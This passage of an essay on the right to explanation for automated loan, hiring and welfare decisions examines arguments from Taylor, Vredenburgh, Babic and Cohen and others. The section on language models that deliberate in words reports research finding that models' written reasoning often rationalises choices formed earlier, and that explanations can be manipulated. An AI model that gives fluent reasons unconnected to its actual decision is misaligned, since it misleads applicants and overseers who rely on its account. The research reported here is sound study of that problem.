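Taylor proposes looking at the effects of the decisions instead. If a system hampers social mobility or promotes racist judicial policies, that is enough reason to act, whatever goes on inside it. Taylor compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face rather than what misogynists think. On that account, one can object to how an institution treats women without proving that anyone there hates them.

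Judging systems by their outcomes works best for fairness and social harm, where the complaint is usually about a pattern. It works less well for autonomy, because a refused applicant can't learn from approval rates by district that they need to wait three years or earn €15,000 more. Taylor admits it is unclear how well outcomes can serve each of the goods, which depends on evidence about outcome audits.

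Taylor's examples also fit poorly with the idea that people are confused to want reasons. The YouTube and mortgage cases show that reasons would be worth having, and Taylor's complaint is that people can't get them from an opaque system.

More importantly, the point about reasons doesn't apply to difference makers, the factors that changed the outcome. A score can depend on a missed payment without the model having a motive, just as a rock can break a window without one. So even if models have no reasons, that counts only against a right to *the model's reasons*, which hardly any law grants. It doesn't count against the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice approved in CK's case. Anyone who opposes that kind of explanation has to rely on Taylor's other two obstacles, availability and burden.

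### What a law-based explanation would be

For the toy formula, a law-based explanation takes three lines. A network seems to make this impossible, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it doesn't. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a network of 10,000 weights that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. Hempel's deductive form would then give:

- A network with these 10,000 weights, connected in this way, turns the figures on any application into an estimated chance of repayment.
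- The bank refuses everyone whose estimate is below 90%.
- This applicant earns €30,000 a year and has four years of credit history and one missed payment.
- So the bank refused this applicant.

Somebody who works through the arithmetic gets, say, 84%, and the refusal follows.

Erasmus and colleagues work through a real system, an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. To explain why it put an image in a particular category, they would list every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the system chooses the most probable category. They argue that the length of this list makes no difference to whether it explains the result. A single law about magnets and ferrous metals can explain why a steel ball moves towards a magnet, and so can many laws about friction, distance and force. The longer version is harder to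 follow but is no less an explanation.

In their view, complexity damages understanding. When people complain that nobody can explain a network, they usually mean that nobody can understand the explanation, and the remedy is to derive a second, clearer explanation from the first. This is a reasonable way to use the words, but it does little for the applicant, who would receive 10,000 numbers, and the Court of Justice has already held that handing over an algorithm doesn't satisfy the GDPR. The whole difficulty is then to produce a second explanation that is still true of the network.

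Hempel also described a statistical form, in which the law makes the event probable instead of certain. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a patient with breast cancer and a mutated *BRCA1* gene. The patient's mutation, together with the law that this mutation makes breast cancer more likely, explains the cancer.

In the loan case, suppose the network has assessed 1,000 people with one missed payment and the bank refused 800 of them. A new applicant with one missed payment has an 80% chance of refusal. This explanation is short and easy to understand, but the probability changes with every further fact. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 had at least six years of credit history, and the bank refused 100 of those and 700 of the other 750. The applicant with four years of history now has a 93% chance of refusal, while someone with six years has a 40% chance. If the bank refuses the second person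 as well, the statistics explain the refusal poorly, because they made approval more likely. Erasmus and colleagues accept that extra facts can lower the probability in this way. They would still call the result an explanation, though a less successful one.

### Where laws about a model are weak

The loan example shows the basic trade-off between completeness and simplicity. Only the network itself accounts for every decision, and it is too complex for anyone to understand. Rules simple enough for people to understand have exceptions, and an applicant who falls among those exceptions often has the best grounds for complaint.

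Laws that describe a model's behavior are also short-lived. The bank can retrain its network overnight, and then the list of weights explains only past decisions. An applicant who planned around the old pattern may find that it no longer holds.

Another weakness comes from how developers train models. As Goodman and Flaxman observed in the 2016 paper that began the argument over the GDPR, standard methods find associations that reliably improve predictions, whether or not they are causal. So "missed payments lower the estimate" may describe the network exactly even if missed payments play no part in causing defaults. Suppose a payment company's computers fail for a day and thousands of careful customers miss a payment. The network will lower its estimates for all of them, as the statement predicts, and will be wrong about most of them.

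A model's accuracy is also a statistical regularity, and it can easily change from one setting to another. Erasmus and colleagues suggest explaining the mammogram system's accuracy by its training procedure and its data, which included 41,479 training images. In testing, the system agreed with experts on 77% of images when choosing among four categories. In a clinic the figure was 90%, so anyone who had treated 77% as a law would have predicted the clinic's results badly. One possible reason for the difference is that the clinic's radiologists could see the system's answer before settling on their own.

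Miller concludes from the psychological research that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations of events unless they are also told what causes the generalisation. For example, an applicant who is correctly told that 93% of similar applicants failed will want to know why they failed.

Causes therefore seem the better half of the proposal. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers currently explain AI systems piecemeal, which leaves it unclear how a system works as a whole, and that society needs this knowledge for purposes such as safety. That is a good reason to inspect a network the way a biologist inspects a cell, but it is less clear that it tells us what to say to one applicant. *Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019) also criticises Miller, among others, for leaving out non-causal explanation, and part of the answer to "why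 84%?" is indeed just mathematics.

Neither causes nor laws settle whether the refusal was right. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing the philosopher Maya Krishnan's work, compares a causal account of a network's output to answering "why did you say that?" by describing your neurons. The description could be accurate and still give the questioner nothing to agree or disagree with.

### People explain machines by purposes too

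Ordinary speakers use reasons when talking about machines, which suggests that reasons don't suit only people. *Explanatory Publics* (2023) observes that explanation by purpose has become more common than causal explanation for computational systems, because people often need to know a system's goal to make sense of what it does.

The most detailed evidence here comes from Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In the first of two studies, 54 people each watched seven animations. The researchers told half of them that the blue car drove itself and the others only that it was a car. For each animation, participants described what the car did and explained why it chose those actions to reach its goal, how its surroundings influenced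 it, and what changes would have made it act differently.

In the second study, 382 other people rated 986 of these answers, which did not include the plain descriptions. Explanations written about the car's goals and about influences on it scored about equally, and both scored slightly higher than statements of what would have changed its behaviour. The best predictor of a high rating was how much the rater thought an explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever question the writer had been answering. Even among the 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained phrases of purpose, such as waiting "to let" someone cross.

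Whether the writers believed a human or a computer was driving made no detectable difference to the ratings or to how much purpose the raters saw. But the rating questions always called the car self-driving, so the study compared how people write about human and automated drivers, not how they judge explanations of each.

The result may not carry over to loans either. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with mechanistic ones. In one of these, a simple program judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. A credit score, which compares a few facts about a person with a cutoff, is more like that program than like a car in traffic.

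Above all, the ratings measured how satisfying the explanations were, not whether they were true. The blue car was animated, so a participant who wrote that it slowed down to protect pedestrians was not describing how any real driving system worked. People readily attribute purposes to things. Miller recounts a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities.

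Purposes can still be useful shorthand. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a goal lets people predict behaviour when circumstances change. For example, a car heading home will find another route if a road is closed. Zerilli draws on a similar idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. The shorthand is less helpful for a credit model, because "it is trying to avoid bad loans" doesn't distinguish an applicant who scores 7 from one who scores 10.

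Human-style explanation can also mislead. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that people understand AI systems through the concepts they use for human behaviour, and may guess wrongly when an explanation leaves something out. An applicant who reads "main factor: one missed payment" could easily conclude that the system took them for a careless person. Jacovi and colleagues treat whether such attributions are ever correct as a separate, philosophical question. They add that experts also understand AI in human terms, which suggests that technical training won't remove the habit.

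The study is good evidence that people don't find reason explanations of machines unnatural, but it provides no evidence that those explanations are true.

### The bank has reasons even if its model has none

A more serious objection is that the applicant was asking the bank for an explanation, not the software. The bank chose to use a model, and a bank can have reasons. People ordinarily talk about groups this way. Miller reports research in which people attributed more intention to groups acting together than to individuals, perhaps because such groups have to agree on a plan first. A credit committee is a very clear example of such a group.

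Taylor anticipates this and accepts that an automated system may have reasons "by proxy", reflecting those of the company behind it. But Taylor replies that companies usually keep these reasons hidden too, so both the system and the company's reasons are opaque to the applicant.

This observation is often correct, but it is a weak argument against a right to explanation. If a company has reasons but hides them, a law can force it to disclose them. Taylor more or less concedes this, saying that if a secretive company became more transparent, people could then reasonably ask for its reasons. The remaining objection is that disclosure is burdensome, which has nothing to do with whether machines have minds.

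Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, go further in the case of public authorities. They hold that administrative law requires the institution's justifying reasons, not the private motives of whoever handled the file. An official who explains a decision therefore already has to reconstruct the institution's reasons. They conclude that a system without motives could still produce an adequate legal explanation, provided that the reasons it gave were good ones. This argument avoids the question of whether machines have reasons, but a good justification that played no part in the decision won't help an applicant find an error that affected it.

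The bank's reasons also have limits. Nobody chose the network's 10,000 weights, so the committee can't give a reason why this applicant came out at 84%. Only causes or difference makers can explain that. A full explanation of a refusal needs both the reasons for what people chose and the causes of what the network then computed.

### Models that deliberate in words

Some deployers may use a language model instead of a scoring model, for example to read job applications. Many recent language models write a passage of reasoning before they answer. The passage weighs considerations and reaches a conclusion, so it closely resembles a reason explanation from the decision-maker.

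*Against Coercion* (2026) says that current language models arguably respond to reasons to some degree. It uses a deliberately weak standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets the standard if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on that reason. For example, a language model appears to respond to a reason if it rejects an application because of a two-year gap in employment but accepts the same application once a note explains that the applicant was ill.

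Much depends on what "recognise" means. The toy formula also responds to a change in the situation, since it approves the loan if the missed payment is removed. But it uses only three numbers, so a note about a hospital stay changes nothing. A language model can take account of considerations that nobody listed in advance. When it works as an agent, it may also try another route after the first one fails, which is the persistence Heider looked for. These abilities distinguish it from a scoring model, but they leave open whether anything counts as a reason *from the model's point of view*.

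Even if a language model has reasons, its written reasoning may not reflect them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that had to choose whether to use a tool, such as a search program. They applied a simple classifier to a model's internal activity and could predict the choice with very high confidence before the model wrote its answer, and sometimes before it wrote any reasoning. Altering that activity to push the model towards the opposite choice reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the choice changed, the written reasoning often rationalised the new one.

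These results are evidence against taking the text at face value. The model may still have had reasons, because a choice that forms early could be a response to something in the request. Similarly, a person who decides at once and finds the arguments afterwards may have acted on a reason other than the one they give.

The claim that machines have no reasons therefore holds for credit scores and similar models, but is open to dispute for language models. That dispute may matter less to a rejected job applicant than Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding. A language model can give the applicant a fluent and sensible reason that had nothing to do with the rejection, whereas a credit model's 10,000 weights don't look like an explanation.

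## The case that enforcing explanation rights would be a mistake

Several critics would oppose a right to explanation even if the bank's model had reasons of its own and could state them in plain words. They object to the burdens the right imposes and think it achieves little.

Some critics argue that people have no moral right to an explanation, so a bank doesn't wrong an applicant by refusing a loan without one. Others argue that a legal right would do harm, or would do less good than other rules. Either claim can be true without the other. Nobody has a moral right to return shoes because they dislike the colour, but many countries give online shoppers a legal right to do so, and it works well enough. People may have a moral right to honesty from their friends, but a law enforcing it would do more harm than good. So the GDPR may be right to grant a legal right to explanation even if there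 is no moral one, and banks may still owe their customers explanations even if a law requiring them would backfire.

### Three versions of the moral right

In *No Right to an Explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no moral right to an explanation in most cases, or to most kinds of explanation. They examine a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They conclude that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or less effective than some alternative at achieving what people want from it.

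A right to an explanation of one refusal is unnecessary if other rights already provide the same protection. In the toy bank, the applicant's file has only three entries, so a right to see and correct them would be enough to find a wrongly recorded missed payment, without any explanation of the score. An explanation also adds little when the score hardly affected the decision. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) describes the US criminal case of Loomis, in which the court found no violation of the defendant's constitutional rights because the judge had relied almost entirely on other facts.

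The same work also describes a case that points the other way. Teachers in Houston challenged the algorithm that scored their performance, and the court found that they could not exercise their right to due process without its "value-added equations, computer source codes, decision rules, and assumptions". They needed to be able to recalculate a score to check it for errors. A loan file with 300 entries raises a similar difficulty, because an applicant who may correct any entry still has to know which ones counted. The charge that the right is superfluous therefore holds for simple or minor scores, but not for the complex and important ones that led people to demand the right. (The teachers needed more than most explanation laws provide, since a list of the main factors would not have let them recalculate anything.)

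Public reason is the idea that those who hold power over people must justify it with reasons that citizens of different moral and religious views could all accept. The bank can say why it uses a network, but nobody can justify each of 10,000 weights in this way, so this version of the right may well be impossible to satisfy in full.

Lazar (2022) gives the best reply in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, arguing that new or newly intense power must in general be legitimate and properly authorised. This depends on publicity, which means that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the power meets those standards. If they cannot do this for a particular network, that is a reason to deny it such power rather than to drop the requirement. This seems right for a court or a welfare agency, but is less clear for one bank among many.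 The argument also supports a duty to the community, which journalists and researchers could use on everyone's behalf, more than it supports a claim that each refused applicant could bring.

It is easier to argue that something other than an explanation would work better when the concern is a whole system. A campaigner who suspects the bank of treating one district harshly could compare approval rates for similar applicants without seeing the model, which is close to what Taylor recommends. But a description of the rule would show immediately that applicants from one district need 12 points and others need 10, whereas approval rates would show the disparity only after the bank had turned down enough people.

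Complexity alone doesn't make explanation impossible, as Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) argues. Its example of a bad explanation is a report that neuron 164 sent a signal to neuron 167. An applicant has no interest in such details, so a good explanation can leave them out. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an explanation must be complete, but it doesn't guarantee that the shorter version will be true of the network.

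### The comparison with science policy

Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and natural science policy, and that nothing warrants the difference. For example, a family can lose its home because a central bank raised interest rates based on an economic model, yet hardly anyone thinks the family has a right to an explanation of the model.

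Unlike the central bank, which knows nothing about this family, the lender refused this applicant because of facts in the applicant's own file. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an Australian public law post, says that when agencies use complex statistical methods to allocate benefits and burdens, citizens may worry that the chain between acknowledged facts and official action is missing or incomplete. Requiring reasons is one way to address that worry. A general interest rate decision has no such chain for the family to check.

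Even if the comparison were exact, it would show only that people are inconsistent, which they could fix by asking for more explanation of science policy. Some explanation laws also cover human decisions. American lenders, for example, must give reasons for refusing credit whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. The comparison is a good argument against treating automation as suspicious in itself, but a weak one against explaining decisions about individuals.

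### The cases they concede

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to achieve something important, such as catching an unjustified decision. But they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

But applicants can't know in advance whether their case is one of the rare ones. Most people who appeal against a criminal conviction lose, but appeals can't be restricted to the wrongly convicted, because courts use appeals to identify them. Vredenburgh's defence in *The Right to Explanation* rests on everyone's interest in understanding decisions and acting on their own behalf, so it doesn't depend on how common errors are. The concession therefore weakens Karlan and Kugelberg's position more than they acknowledge. Rarity matters if explanations are useful only for catching mistakes and explaining every decision is expensive.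 A lender that can print the main factors on every refusal letter at little cost doesn't need to predict which applicants will use them.

### A remedy that people have to use themselves

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, worry more about what a legal right to explanation does in practice. Unlike critics who think that explanations of complex models are unobtainable, they hold that meaningful information about an algorithm's logic is more feasible to provide than people commonly think. They fear that this feasibility makes matters worse by encouraging a "transparency fallacy", in which people get the illusion of a remedy instead of real help.

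This concern comes from privacy law, where individual rights have long placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. To use such a right, a person has to know it exists, make a request, understand the reply, spot the mistake and then contest it. CK's dispute over a cheap phone contract went all the way to the EU's highest court, but most people would have bought a different plan instead of pursuing it.

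Edwards and Veale want more attention given to measures that don't depend on the affected person, including impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act for users. New York City takes roughly this approach to hiring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the city's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and notice of their use. Because of the audits, an applicant doesn't have to discover a biased tool alone before anyone examines it.

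Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) offer a partial reply in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they argue that explaining automated decisions doesn't necessarily require the public to understand how algorithms work. An applicant can use the sentence "without the missed payment, you would have got the loan" without knowing what a neural network is. But this spares people only the technical work, and they still have to ask for the explanation, dispute the decision and perhaps sue.

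The court cases are a better answer. The ruling in CK now applies to deployers across the EU, including those whose customers will never complain. Worker Info Exchange won its case against Uber for drivers who could hardly have fought it alone. One stubborn claimant or organisation can help many other people, though this also supports Edwards and Veale's view that agencies should act for users. They themselves say that rights deserve "a firm place in the toolbox". Their argument is a good reason not to rely on explanation rights alone, but it does not justify repealing them.

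### Decisions need explaining, not decision-makers

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) objects to the many AI ethics statements from companies, campaigners and academics that require AI to be "explicable". An explicable system, in Robbins's sense, supplies the considerations behind its decisions so that a human can accept, challenge or overrule them. Robbins thinks this requirement should apply to particular decisions rather than to AI in general. Robbins's daughter, for example, owes an explanation when she hits her brother, but she has done nothing wrong when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would be odd to insist that children in general be explicable.

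Many uses of AI need as little explanation as the dancing. A bank's software may block a card because a payment looks fraudulent, and the customer then confirms the payment. Another program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it detects cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. A blanket requirement to explain decisions would prohibit it. Robbins goes too far in adding that the program cannot cause harm. He concedes in a footnote that operators might start to assume that no alert means no heart attack, and miss one they would have noticed on their own.

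Supporters of reason-giving can accept Robbins's main point. AUSPUBLAW agrees that a driver filmed going through a red light needs only a simple description of what happened, and that explanation can be a luxury when little is at stake. The main explanation laws draw a similar line. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Robbins therefore has a good argument against slogans about explicable AI, but only a weak one against these laws.

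Robbins thinks that a refused loan does need explaining, and concludes that banks shouldn't use machine learning for loan decisions but should automate them with rules that people have written. This is stricter than any of the five laws compared earlier.

Robbins also doubts that the applicant is the right person to receive the explanation. If the bank cites a high debt-to-income ratio, the applicant can't tell whether it is high enough to justify a refusal, but an experienced loan officer can. This is a good reason to explain the score to the officer as well, but not to keep the explanation from the applicant, who may need it to contest an error or plan a second attempt, and Robbins allows for both.

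### Robbins's catch

Robbins then argues that explicable machine learning is pointless. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and a person reviews the explanation for each decision. The reviewer would reject a refusal based on the applicant being short and living in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood, but accept an approval based on low debt compared with savings and high income compared with rent. To do this, the reviewer must already know which considerations are acceptable, so the bank could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

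This leaves out how much each consideration should count. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) gives an example, though it isn't aimed at Robbins. A fictional law school has decided to judge applicants only by their undergraduate grades and their scores on the LSAT, an entrance test, but it doesn't know how to weigh the two, so it fits the weights to records of past students. Similarly, the toy bank's committee may be sure that missed payments are relevant but not know whether to subtract one point or five.

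A reviewer can also recognise a bad consideration, such as an applicant's star sign, without a complete list of the good ones. Robbins anticipates that a model might discover something new, for example that a certain eye colour indicates a disease, and answers that people could test the discovery and then write it into an ordinary program. That is feasible for one factor, but much less so for thousands of interacting weights. The catch does not prove that explicable machine learning is redundant, but it is still reasonable to prefer simple models where a decision needs explaining, as Babic and Cohen do.

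### A second model's story

Babic and Cohen distinguish interpretable models, whose workings an ordinary person can follow, from what the industry calls explainable AI. With explainable AI, a deployer makes decisions using a black-box model, then builds a simple second model to approximate it. The explanation an applicant receives comes from the second model, even though the deployer used the first to decide.

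LIME, one of the leading methods, is a form of feature attribution, meaning that it divides a model's output among the inputs. It compares the black-box model with simple weighted sums on cases around one applicant. For each case it squares the gap between the two outputs, and it counts the gap more heavily if the case resembles the applicant. It then adds a penalty for complexity:

total = weighted squared gaps + complexity penalty

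The weighted sum with the lowest total becomes the explanation. Mathematics doesn't determine how to measure resemblance or complexity, so two analysts could get different explanations of the same refusal.

Babic and Cohen's law school example shows how such an explanation can mislead an applicant. On invented data about 150 students, a weighted sum makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six, although the network wrongly rejects two good candidates and the weighted sum only one. They then approximate the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection with a straight line. The line and the curve almost coincide for average applicants. But a student with an LSAT score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

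They compare such methods to a court clerk who looks for a pattern in the morning's cases to explain why a judge refused a prisoner parole. Everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, so the clerk tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason. The pattern is real, but the judge may never have thought about diplomas. If everyone released that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, the same method would have given the missing T-shirt as the reason.

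Babic and Cohen also take it as a sign of insincerity that LIME gives different applicants different explanations, but that inference seems hasty. The toy bank applies one formula to everybody, yet a missed payment explains one refusal and a low income explains another. In a network, the effect of a missed payment can vary with income, so two different local explanations could both be accurate. The more serious problem is that an explanation that fits an applicant's present position may not fit the position they are trying to reach. Someone who plans to raise a test score by ten points needs to know how the model behaves at the higher score.

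Counterfactual explanations largely avoid this objection because they don't require imitating the model. The bank can remove the missed payment from the file and run its own model again. If the answer changes, the missed payment made a difference, whatever happens inside the network. Babic and Cohen more or less grant this. They say the rejected student could learn what she needs by trying different scores on the network itself, and they don't oppose the practice, though they expect limited benefits. One limit is that the school may update the network before she applies again.

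So the charge works against passing off an imitation as the original, but not against explanation rights as a whole. Babic and Cohen wouldn't require interpretable models everywhere, because some are less accurate. But they tentatively suggest that a ban on opaque models may be appropriate where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake. Such a ban would give affected people more than most explanation laws do.

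### Whether any good reason will do

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has a different reply, which Babic and Cohen discuss at length. She thinks people mainly want to know whether a decision is justified under their community's rules. In her view, a bank that can't tell why its black-box model rejected an applicant may still cite any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low credit score or a short work history, but not the applicant's race.

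Babic and Cohen answer with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader might slow down because of thick cloud, something on the ground, or the other plane falling too far behind. All three are good reasons, but the pilot behind has to know the actual one to predict when the leader will slow down again. They also imagine a judge who cites a lack of remorse to justify longer sentences, but only when the defendant is Black. This pattern is racist even though the reason given for each sentence is acceptable.

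Babic and Cohen are clearly right about planning. An applicant who spends three years lengthening a work history that the model ignored has gained nothing from hearing a legitimate reason. Hadfield has a point about contesting decisions, because an applicant who knows only the true factors can't judge whether the bank was entitled to use them. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that people who contest a decision need to see its rationale as well as how the system works. The applicant needs both the real factors and a justification.

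### What reasons do in law

The most direct argument that a legal right could do harm comes from Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*. They ask why the law demands reasons from human decision-makers, and find four functions:

- Better decisions: people who have to give reasons think more slowly and carefully, and avoid choices they would struggle to defend.
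- Due process: somebody who knows the reasons can prepare an appeal and judge its chances, and a court has a record to review.
- Human agency: reasons treat the affected person as someone to persuade and not merely to coerce, and they let the decision-maker act as a rational agent.
- Authority: people accept decisions more readily when reasons accompany them, which strengthens the institution that decides.

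Some opponents of enforcing explanation rights argue that explanations don't improve machine decisions, because a program is not under pressure from colleagues or appeal courts. It produces the same score whether or not anyone will ask for an explanation. These opponents accept that designers and deployers might feel some pressure, but expect the effect to be small.

That expectation looks too pessimistic. The toy bank's credit committee chooses the model, and it would choose differently if it knew it had to explain every refusal. A rule against models too complex to explain, like the withdrawn American one, can improve decisions before the software scores anyone.

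They argue that due process fails because the usual methods produce clues for engineers instead of explanations that an ordinary person could use. Many people could not make much sense of a chart of feature importance, and some struggle even with a bar chart. The two sides are also adversaries, since the applicant wants to change the result and the lender may want to protect its method. This gives the lender a motive to be vague, and several techniques exist for manipulating explanations. The difficulty of reading charts is easy to fix, because a counterfactual explanation fits in a sentence. The conflict of interest is harder to fix. The Houston teachers needed to recalculate their own scores, which suggests that affected people need a way to check what a deployer tells them.

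A program has no human agency for reasons to express. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also question whether a machine's explanation can show respect for the affected person, but leave that question to philosophers. A bank can avoid it by having its staff take responsibility for the letter.

Some critics of explanation rights think machine explanations are too effective at strengthening a decision-maker's authority. They note that GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, could write coherent explanations even for wrong answers. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also reproduce a survey of studies up to 2017, which found that interest in using explanations to show how systems worked had levelled off, while interest in using them to increase trust and to persuade had risen sharply. Someone whose application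 is refused by a bank might therefore accept a mistaken decision that they would have challenged if the bank had given no explanation.

This danger is real, and Esakkiraja and colleagues' more recent finding that language models often rationalise choices that researchers have reversed makes it more plausible. But abolishing the right wouldn't remove the danger. Banks could still send soothing letters but would no longer have to make them accurate. The ruling in CK already requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what actually produced the output. The argument therefore supports inspecting explanations more than giving them up. It is strongest where nobody can check whether an explanation is faithful. In those cases, a legal right may well leave people worse off than if the bank admitted that it doesn't know. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have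 an alternative.

### Who benefits from an explanation

Vredenburgh, a leading defender of the right, has raised another possible harm. In the abstract of a talk listed by PhilTech Talks, she says the right seems "objectionably inegalitarian" in consumer credit because its consequences differ from person to person. For instance, the toy bank might truthfully tell two applicants that €15,000 more income would get them the loan. One could take a better-paid job next month, while the other couldn't because they are caring for a sick parent.

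Unequal benefits alone don't make the right harmful, since the letter leaves the carer no worse off. The carer would be worse off if the bank raised its interest rates to pay for explanations, or if it had a fixed sum to lend and gave it to those who could act on their explanations.

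## The case for keeping explanation rights

Vredenburgh may worry about who gains most from explanations, but she still thinks people have a right to them. *The Right to Explanation* opens with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which Josef K. is arrested and nobody tells him the charge. He spends a year in a legal process whose rules he never learns, and then the authorities kill him. The story has no computers in it, and Vredenburgh means her argument to cover any institution that keeps people ignorant of its rules, whether officials or software apply them.

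### What a right has to show

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom a right is a limit on what people and institutions may choose to do. Freedom of association, for example, gives people control over whom they meet and stops powerful people from interfering. Limits like this are a burden on whoever has to respect them, so a proposed right must pass three tests:

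1. It protects a weighty interest that many people share and that is under threat.
2. It is necessary, in the sense that it protects the interest better than the alternatives.
3. Its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject it.

Karlan and Kugelberg's charge that explanations are superfluous is aimed at the second test, and Taylor's worry about burdens at the third.

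### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh wants to protect people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", her name for a group of abilities that Josef K. lacks. He has no say in what the rules are, he can't adjust his behaviour to follow them, and he can't challenge a mistake. The last two abilities are connected, because the refused applicant has good reason to spend three years building up a credit history only if they can expect the bank to apply its rule properly and to correct the result if it doesn't.

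This interest matters more in some institutions than in others. Vredenburgh limits the right to an explanation to institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people make rules for others, often without knowing much about their lives. An institution is non-voluntary if people can't realistically stay out of it, because it coerces them or because it distributes goods they need for a fair start in life. Courts and welfare agencies clearly qualify, and so can employers and lenders.

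She argues that power in such institutions is neither legitimate nor fair unless the people under it can advocate for themselves. Most people accept this about punishment, which is legitimate only if the person punished had a chance to obey the law. Similarly, a competition for jobs is unfair if only some candidates can find out what the employer is looking for.

Vredenburgh partly accepts the objection that a refused applicant can try another bank. She thinks a detailed explanation of any one scoring model would matter less if the government made banks use several different ones. By the same reasoning, a small lender with many competitors owes its applicants less of an explanation than a credit agency whose score most lenders use.

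### The explanations she has in mind

Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people two kinds of explanation, both based on rules. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it in a particular case. It is a modest kind of justification, since it need not persuade every reasonable citizen. People need it to comment on rules and contest decisions. A causal explanation states the rule and general facts about what people can do to satisfy it. People need it to plan.

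Her example of commenting on rules comes from the United States, where agencies must publish their reasons for a proposed rule when they ask for public comment. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Someone who saw the proposal without the reasons for it would have had little useful to say.

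People may need an explanation to contest a decision, even when they have evidence that something went wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs that he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the worst result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint without an explanation from any employer. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants would not have known that a red score was worth complaining about. Similarly, a woman who learns that she was turned down for a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

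None of this requires anyone to report what the decision-maker was thinking. Vredenburgh says that people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing the motives behind a particular decision. The right she defends can therefore still apply when the decision comes from a scoring model, which has no motives.

Vredenburgh's causal explanations are more surprising, because they describe what leads people to repay loans and leave out how the applicant's data moved the score. She prefers them partly because they discourage gaming. If a university ranking counts sports facilities as a sign of student welfare, universities can climb it by building gyms that do little for students. The toy bank might explain that it lends to people who are likely to repay, and that people with three months' savings repay more often. But its formula doesn't use savings, so an applicant could follow the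 advice, become a safer borrower and still score 7. Vredenburgh also requires the bank to state its rule, which would help only if the stated rule matches the model. The kind of counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice approved in CK's case is more useful to this applicant than a causal one.

### Whether the cost is tolerable

Vredenburgh argues that a simple explanation is cheap but may leave out what the person needs, while a detailed one is expensive to tailor to each case and useful mainly to experts. She proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to someone who can help.

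She uses an Australian example to show how useful a general description can be. The government's program for detecting overpaid welfare benefits treated people's yearly income as if they had earned it evenly over the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so they received notices for debts they didn't owe. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without an explanation of their own notice.

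Indiana's attempt to automate its welfare decisions shows why people need helpers. People received refusals that cited a "failure to cooperate". Before automation, they could have called a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing, but afterwards they had nobody to call. A caseworker who sees many refusals can also notice unfair patterns that no single claimant could.

Vredenburgh cites laws that already require reasons, such as employment and administrative law, as evidence that the burden is tolerable. They show that institutions can meet some duty to explain, but the duty she proposes is more demanding than most. American lenders, for example, don't have to defend the factors they list or pay for anyone to help the applicant.

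A larger cost comes from models that nobody can summarise accurately. Vredenburgh would let a bank use a complex model and explain it with simpler rules that are roughly true of it. But rough rules can mislead, as they did the student in Babic and Cohen's invented law school. Vredenburgh accepts that this will sometimes happen, and her answer depends on the stakes:

- If little is at stake, there is no right to explanation.
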